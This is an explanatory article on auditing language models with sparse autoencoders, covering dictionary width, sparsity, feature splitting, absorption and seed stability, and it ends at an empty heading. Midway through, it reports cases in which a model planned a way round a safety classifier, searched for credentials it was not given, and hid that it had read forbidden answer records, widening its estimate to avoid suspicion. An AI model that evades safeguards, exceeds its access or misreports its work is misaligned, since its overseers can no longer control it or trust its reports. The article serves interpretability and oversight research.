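# Auditing AI models with sparse autoencoders whose features are not unique

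## What a dictionary audit looks for and what canonical features would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned set of thousands or millions called a dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Safety auditors search dictionaries for latents that fire when a model lies, flatters its user or pursues an objective its developers didn't intend. But the latents depend on the dictionary's size, its sparsity setting and the random starting point of its training run (the seed), so two auditors of the same model can search different sets of latents. How much an audit can establish depends on how these differences affect each of its steps.

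### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) audited models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which each list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the entries, and a model can represent a property of the text by moving its activations along a direction.

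Early attempts to interpret single neurons were discouraging because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, which is called superposition. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most text, so two features that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

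Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in a network small enough to inspect. They trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 input features. Each neuron served a single feature when every feature was always active, but several when each feature was active about one time in a thousand. Whether neurons in large language models mix features to this extent is again in dispute. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argue that neurons are much more readable than the field had concluded. SAEs were a response to the older view that neurons are hard to read.

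An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into latent activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

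Here $\mathbf{x}$ has $n$ entries and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $m$, one per latent. The number $m$, called the dictionary's width, is usually much larger than $n$. Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs it also zeroes all but the $k$ largest values. Latent $i$ is active, or fires, when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. Its direction is column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

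Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty. The function $S$ grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly (a common choice is the sum of the latent activations), and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Designs that fix $k$ can drop the penalty. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and L0 stayed between about 35 and 44. In the largest dictionary, fewer than one latent in two thousand fires on a typical token.

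This loss has no term for what a latent means or how the model's later layers use the activations. A dictionary can therefore score well even if some of its latents match nothing the model uses, so an auditor has to establish separately that a latent matches something the model uses.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. An SAE dictionary can fail each of these conditions.

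*Unique* means there is one correct list of features, with no equally good variants. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer model. With 512 latents, one fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did: one mostly on the letters, one mostly on the digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. Neither list is mistaken, so the features are not unique in this sense.

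*Complete* means that the list leaves nothing out. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 latents has no counterpart. The smaller dictionary's closest directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to that latent, where 1 would mean the same direction. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error also rises more, by 0.59 compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

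*Atomic* means that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues found a latent for Albert Einstein whose direction they could rebuild from more general pieces, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

"Atomic" may not have a fixed meaning. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". If these questions have no answer, no dictionary can be the correct set of atomic features.

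The hope that SAEs would nonetheless arrive at a canonical list goes back to Bricken and colleagues. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same content in less detail. But they took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features, and they allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed idea.

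The word "unlimited" creates a problem, which Smith takes from Leo Gao, then at OpenAI. With enough latents, an SAE can assign one to every data point in its training set. It can then reconstruct each data point perfectly with a single active latent, which gives close to the lowest possible loss under the formula above but explains nothing. So if a set of true features exists, width alone does not identify it, and the auditor has to choose a width on other grounds.

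### The steps of an audit

A dictionary audit runs through five steps.

1. Choose a dictionary. The auditor trains an SAE or takes a published one, and thereby settles the layer, the width, the sparsity and the seed. Wu and Che point out that with ordinary SAEs every new model needs a fresh dictionary and a fresh round of interpretation.
2. Find candidate latents. One way is to run the model on contrastive pairs, texts that match except that one involves the behaviour in question, and keep the latents that respond differently. Another is to search the auto-labels, descriptions that a language model writes after seeing the text on which each latent fires most.
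3. Check the labels. Wu and Che treat an auto-label as a hypothesis, to test on held-out examples, on prompts altered in one respect, and by intervening on the latent to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
4. Test whether the latents detect the behaviour, on cases with known answers that played no part in selecting them.
5. State a finding.

Mistakes in one step carry into the next, which cannot correct them. If the dictionary lacks a latent at the first step, that latent cannot appear in the second, however carefully the others are labeled.

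Anthropic described a similar audit in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company trained one SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used contrastive pairs to find latents for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and awareness of being evaluated. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude clustered the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. People reviewed the most worrying clusters. For each latent, this threshold flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred however the model behaves, so the audit depends heavily on the sorting that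 follows.

The fourth step needs a baseline, and the standard one is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property directly from the activations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* has a toy version. Suppose a model has three neurons, and its activations on cat-related text average (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and new activations that point the same way suggest cats. A trained probe learns a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ from the labels, then gives activations $\mathbf{x}$ the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$. It needs no dictionary, but it finds only the property labelled in its training examples.

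Researchers usually grade both methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two deceptive transcripts 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1. It orders three of the four deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For an SAE, the score can be the activation of one latent or the output of a probe trained on $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) takes the second approach to detect deception. It uses the same probes on the same layer of Google's Gemma-2-27B, once on the raw activations and once on a dictionary of 131,072 latents, so that any difference comes from the dictionary.

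AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an auditor also has to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, linear probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999 but a mean F1 of 0.974. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. A good AUROC also doesn't show that the detector has found the variable behind the data. In one experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a linear probe kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on test data unlike its training data, while a measure of how well it recovered the underlying variables fell to 0.07.

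### Two inferences from a latent

Auditors want to use a dictionary to conclude that a model is deceiving if a deception latent fires, and that it is not deceiving if no such latent fires. These two conclusions depend on different properties of the dictionary.

A latent's firing is good evidence of deception only if the latent is specific, meaning that it fires on deception and on little else. Specificity is easiest to measure for a property that can be checked automatically, such as Arabic script, which has its own block of character codes. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the latent fired, 81% were Arabic. The share was 25% where it barely fired and 98% where it fired strongly, so weak firing is much poorer evidence of Arabic than strong firing. Deception has no comparable set of character codes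 to check a latent against.

A latent as specific as one for evasion may fire even when the model doesn't believe it is doing anything wrong. In one session that Anthropic examined, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way round the block. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote the plan. A second tool, a model trained to describe activations in words, indicated that Mythos Preview regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The second tool can invent details, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this reading is uncertain.

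Steering with a latent, which means adding or suppressing its direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes, helps here. In another session, Mythos Preview had searched for credentials it had not been given, and Anthropic steered with a latent for "unsafe and risky code". Suppressing the latent reduced the searching, but so did amplifying it, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. The latent clearly affected the model's behaviour, but an auditor could not tell from a high activation alone whether the model would search for credentials or refuse the task.

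Despite these difficulties, an inference from a latent's firing can still hold when the dictionary is not canonical. The inference concerns a single latent, which an auditor can test on its own, and it does not matter much if another dictionary would have split the model's activations into different features.

Concluding that a model is not deceptive because no deception latent fires requires far more. The dictionary must be complete, with a latent for every form of deception the model can represent, the auditor must have found all of those latents, and each must fire whenever its form of deception occurs. Elhage and colleagues discussed completeness in 2022 as a way to gain confidence that a model will never "deliberately deceive", since an auditor who could enumerate every feature could say that certain mechanisms do not exist. Smith doubts that checking every feature is a good strategy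 unless everything the model represents has its own direction, which is a strong hypothesis. A chess player can follow the rule for moving a knight without representing the rule explicitly, and a model might likewise be disposed to mislead without having a single direction for that disposition.

The Arabic latent shows a more mundane way that a latent's failure to fire can mislead. In a random sample, it didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired on those instead. An auditor who watched only the first latent would have recorded no Arabic there. The latents together also miss some of a model's activity. Wu and Che's shared dictionaries, each trained on four models at once, left between 31% and 53% of the variance in the models' activations unexplained. A dictionary for a single model has an easier task but also leaves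 some variance unexplained, and an auditor who reads only the latents won't see it.

In the same system card, Anthropic drew an inference from the absence of active latents. The instructions for a task forbade Mythos Preview to read certain database records that contained the answer. The model wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing this, widening its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that it first saw the answer by accident. This absence is stronger evidence than most, because latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so the dictionary could evidently detect that kind of misconduct in this transcript. Still, Anthropic would also have found no concerning latents active during the query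 if the model had planned the leak in a way for which the dictionary has no latent.

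## Choosing the dictionary's size

An auditor who trains a dictionary chooses its width and sparsity before seeing any latents, and one who downloads a published dictionary accepts someone else's choices. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats width as the researcher's choice, separate from the unknown number of features in the model. Width and sparsity strongly affect whether a concept such as dishonesty gets one latent, several partial ones or none.

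### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary might contain concepts that a smaller one lacks, or it might cover the same concepts with more latents. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and to two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

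Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per active latent. A researcher can therefore add a term from a larger dictionary to a smaller one for the same layer, and only needs to blend the two decoder offsets. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means the smaller dictionary already had that information and the sum now counts it twice.

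There are far too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by direction. For each latent $i$ in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one:

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the decoder directions of the smaller dictionary, and $s_i$ is the highest cosine similarity between $\mathbf{w}_i$ and any $\mathbf{v}_j$. A latent counts as novel if its $s_i$ is below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Leask and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data, so the exact split depends partly on their judgement.

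Adding latents from the 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary to the 768-latent one tended to reduce the error when the latents were below the threshold and increase it when they were above. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including the "make sure" latent described earlier.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold, and then swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, in four doublings, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Adding novel latents raised L0. Swapping groups lowered it on average, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both steps reduced the error on average.

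Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.46 at 12,288. The last doubling, to 98,304 latents, still lowered it from 1.21 to 1.14, so none of these dictionaries looks complete. This is a reason for an auditor to prefer a wide dictionary, because it may have a latent for a concept that has none in a smaller one.

### Latents made of other latents

The linked groups also included latents in the larger dictionaries that each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if training had merged them. Feature splitting doesn't explain these, because in splitting one broad latent becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as the base64 latent did.

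Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue".

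The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, as a short calculation shows. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ of length 1, and the activation vector is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$. Two separate latents, each with activation 1, rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ exactly. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, it is $2\lambda$ for these two latents. A single latent with the direction $(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$ also rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. (Directions have a fixed length, usually 1, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.) In designs that allow only $k$ active latents, merging two latents lets another one be active. Merging has these advantages even if the model computes colour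 and shape independently.

Making the dictionary wider doesn't remove the incentive. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies the same argument to every data point at which two latents fire. The argument leads to the extreme case described earlier, one latent per data point, so splitting can continue indefinitely as the width grows. Although this result is about the limit, it explains why the larger GPT-2 dictionaries contained merged latents.

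To find out how common such merging is, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild each latent's direction, using about 4 of them at a time. The Einstein latent involved meta-latents for scientists, fame, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby involved meta-latents for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

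The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. To test whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latent descriptions matched best. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

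This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic. It's weaker evidence that the pieces they split into are more basic, since the latents of small dictionaries also have faults, and meta-latents leave nearly half of the variance unexplained. The latent for the Android operating system involved a meta-latent for Californian cities, which looks more like an association than a component. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods identify neither canonical units nor the right width for a task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they regard the link between latents and human concepts as an open problem.

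The same merging can affect an audit. A large dictionary might have latents for "flattery about code" and "flattery about essays" but none for flattery in general. Each latent would be easy to label, but an auditor who tested only the first would miss the flattery about essays.

### Latents with holes

Feature absorption is harder to spot than splitting or merging, which leave latents whose labels are roughly right. In absorption, a general latent seems to keep its meaning but doesn't fire on some of the cases its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with a task whose answers are easy to check, identifying the first letter of a word.

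Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models. One dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 was 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead.

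The "short" latent also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the direction a linear probe learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting its activation to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting its activation to zero no longer had a significant effect.

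The calculation for the blue square applies here too, because "short" implies "starts with S" and the model represents both whenever it reads the word. If the "short" latent's direction includes the S direction, the general latent can stay off for that word without loss of accuracy, which lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one feature could fire only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent turned off whenever the specific feature was present.

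To measure absorption across many dictionaries, they started from the words whose first letter the linear probe classified correctly. The absorption rate is the share of those words on which none of the main latents for the letter fire and one other latent clearly supplies the letter to the model. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in dictionaries with greater width or lower L0. The measure is conservative because it ignores cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the letter together.

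Detecting a word's first letter is very different from detecting deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, but these also need a list of cases with known answers. Absorption could still affect a deception latent, because it only requires that one concept imply another, and particular kinds of deception imply deception. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where an auditor would need a latent to track the behaviour fully. An auto-label does not reveal the cases a latent misses, because the labelling model sees text on which the latent fires. If a "dishonesty" latent never fires on false claims about having run a test, the text used to label it will contain no such claims.

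### Too narrow or too sparse

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that small dictionaries have a different problem. If a dictionary has no room for a concept, training tends to mix part of that concept into the latents for correlated ones, because representing two concepts imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly. In the simplest case, a single latent had to represent two features, the second of which fired only when the first did. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

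They then looked for this effect, which they call hedging, in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along those of the new ones. If the old latents had held none of the new concepts, the shift would have been no larger than chance. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. So a narrower dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging.

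Sparsity has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue against the common practice of treating L0 as a free choice between accuracy and simplicity. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, and at 5 every latent was a mixture.

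At an L0 of 5, the faulty dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher who picked the dictionary with the lower error would have discarded the correct one. Starting with a low L0 and raising it to 11 during training didn't fully repair the latents.

The mixing includes concepts that rarely occur together. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent changes several concepts at once, some of them in combinations that never appeared in training, so the resulting change in behaviour is poor evidence about any one concept.

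For real models nobody knows the true L0, so they propose a check that needs only the decoder:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\right|$$

This is the average similarity, ignoring sign, between all pairs of the dictionary's $m$ directions. Latents that contain parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions, so mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. Many of the published dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

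Smaller values worked better in other experiments. In the first-letter task, single latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 dictionaries on eight measures and found no L0 that was best for all of them, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. Low values often made latents easier for people to interpret, while higher ones reduced absorption.

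The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A classifier that combines several latents can set a separate threshold for each, so it tolerates latents that fire too often, but a latent used alone as an alarm doesn't have that protection. In the first-letter results, latents had high precision (the share of firings that are correct) and low recall (the share of cases caught) at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. Low recall is the worse fault for an auditor who wants to conclude anything from a latent not firing, which is a reason to include a dictionary with a higher L0 than usual. $c_{\text{dec}}$ isn't precise enough to settle the disagreement either. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

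### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to rebuild the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The main part of the loss adds up the errors of these nested dictionaries:

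$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Suppose a general latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and a specific latent for "short" comes much later. If the general latent stays off for "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S information and its error rises. Training to reduce this error therefore tends to keep the general latent on.

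Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B than in BatchTopK dictionaries, a standard design that fixes L0 by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

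They saw the same thing in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents included one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that also fired on "Lily".

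The Matryoshka dictionary's direct drawbacks are modest. At an L0 of 40 it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and it took about 50% longer to train. A less obvious drawback is hedging, which occurs because the innermost dictionaries are narrow. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues reduced it by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards. This improved several scores over both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary SAE, but they didn't expect any single setting to remove both hedging and absorption.

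The general advantage of Matryoshka latents is less certain. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts separate. One removes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how far the classifier recovers. The other removes the latents for one category and checks that the classifiers for other categories still work. Chanin found both tests unreliable in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). With many latents removed, the scores fell as a dictionary trained for longer, and the first test ranked a perfect dictionary of artificial features below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin didn't assess the absorption test, so that result is unaffected.

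Tests on artificial data with known features haven't settled the question either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the true features best of the five designs, despite their poor reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they did worst of four in a run on the same benchmark. The average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.309 and 0.375 for Matryoshka at two sparsity settings, and 0.644 and 0.825 for TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token. The first study varied L0 from 15 to 45, around the true value of 34, while the second used 20 and 100. The two studies also scored the match between directions differently. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither study tested that.

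The advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries also depends on sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found them strongest at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often no better than other designs above 200. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that the best L0 is near 200 for models of this size, the largest gains occur where L0 is too low. A Matryoshka dictionary is still a sensible choice for an auditor who wants one broad latent for a concept, and the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is the best evidence for it.

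### Coverage and recall

The choice of dictionary size can mislead an auditor. In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 passages known to be deceptive. A small dictionary has one "dishonesty" latent, which fires on 700 of them. In a larger dictionary, seven narrower latents together fire on the same 700, and the most active one fires on 250. The larger dictionary also has a new latent that fires on 100 passages the small dictionary missed.

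| | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on deceptive passages | 1 | 8 |
| Recall of the best single latent | 70% | 25% |
| Coverage by all of these latents together | 70% | 80% |

The larger dictionary detects more of the deception, but scoring only its best latent makes it look much worse. The seven narrow latents are a case of splitting, and the eighth is what Leask and colleagues call a novel latent. Someone who uses only the larger dictionary's best latent misses 750 passages, compared with 300 for the small dictionary.

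Using a group of latents can also raise more false alarms than using one. Suppose each of these latents, in either dictionary, also fires on 10 of 1,000 honest passages, and no two fire on the same honest passage. The small dictionary then raises 10 false alarms and the larger one raises 80. Across all 2,000 passages, about 99% of the small dictionary's alarms are correct, compared with about 91% of the larger one's. In a real audit, where deceptive passages are rare, the extra false alarms would matter much more.

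Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task. For an audit, this means scoring each width on labelled examples of the behaviour, using both the best single latent and groups of related latents. A k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents, is a convenient way to find these groups. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues increased $k$ by one at a time and counted a concept as split when an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, F1 for the letter L jumped between $k=1$ and $k=2$ because the dictionary had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L.

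The auditor can then use decoder similarity to compare the groups at different widths. If every latent in the larger dictionary's group closely matches one in the smaller dictionary's group, the larger dictionary has mostly divided the same content differently. A latent without a close match may detect a form of the behaviour that the smaller dictionary misses, so the auditor should read the passages on which only that latent fires.

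The scores are also noisy, so small differences between dictionaries mean little. Chanin ran the same tests five times on one published dictionary. The most reliable test used k-sparse probes on 113 datasets, and two single runs had to differ by about 0.008 in accuracy at $k=5$ before the difference was trustworthy. For an older version with only five datasets, the threshold was 0.035 at $k=1$. An auditor with one behaviour and a few hundred examples will probably see more noise than this, and retraining the dictionary from another seed adds further variation.

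Adding latents to a group can only raise its coverage, and a search through 65,000 latents will find some that fit the labelled examples by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the group using one set of examples, score it on another, and apply the same limit on false alarms to every dictionary. In the invented example, a limit of 10 false alarms would restrict the larger dictionary to its best latent, and its recall of 25% would be lower than the small dictionary's. With a limit of 80, the larger dictionary would have the higher recall, at 80% compared with 70%.

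## Retraining the dictionary with another random seed

After choosing the width, sparsity and training data, an auditor still has to choose a seed, which sets the dictionary's initial random weights. This choice is arbitrary and unrelated to the language model, so a latent that appears in only one run is weaker evidence about the model than one that appears in every run. A second auditor who wants to repeat a finding needs to know how often its latents reappear with other seeds.

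### Matching latents between runs

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order. Latent 500 in one run may match latent 9,000 in another, or no latent at all, so researchers must pair the latents before comparing the runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, the rows of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ that determine when each latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

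A simpler rule matches each latent to the one with the closest decoder direction in the other run, provided the match passes the same threshold, and lets several latents share a partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both this rule and one-to-one pairing on decoder directions. The two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%, so the choice of pairing method matters little.

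Latents that match in every run usually fire on the same text, although the matching threshold looks lenient (a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees). In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small research model, and compared the activations of matched latents token by token. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other run.

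The runs also have to be independent. Archetypal SAEs, which build each latent's direction from the centres of clusters in the data, had seemed unusually reproducible. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs being compared had started from identical decoders, so their agreement at the end was not evidence that training converges. When each run started from a different decoder, archetypal dictionaries agreed less than ordinary TopK ones. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from a latent to its closest counterpart was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK.

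Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same seed. An auditor who finds similar latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs therefore cannot treat the two as independent runs.

### How many latents recur

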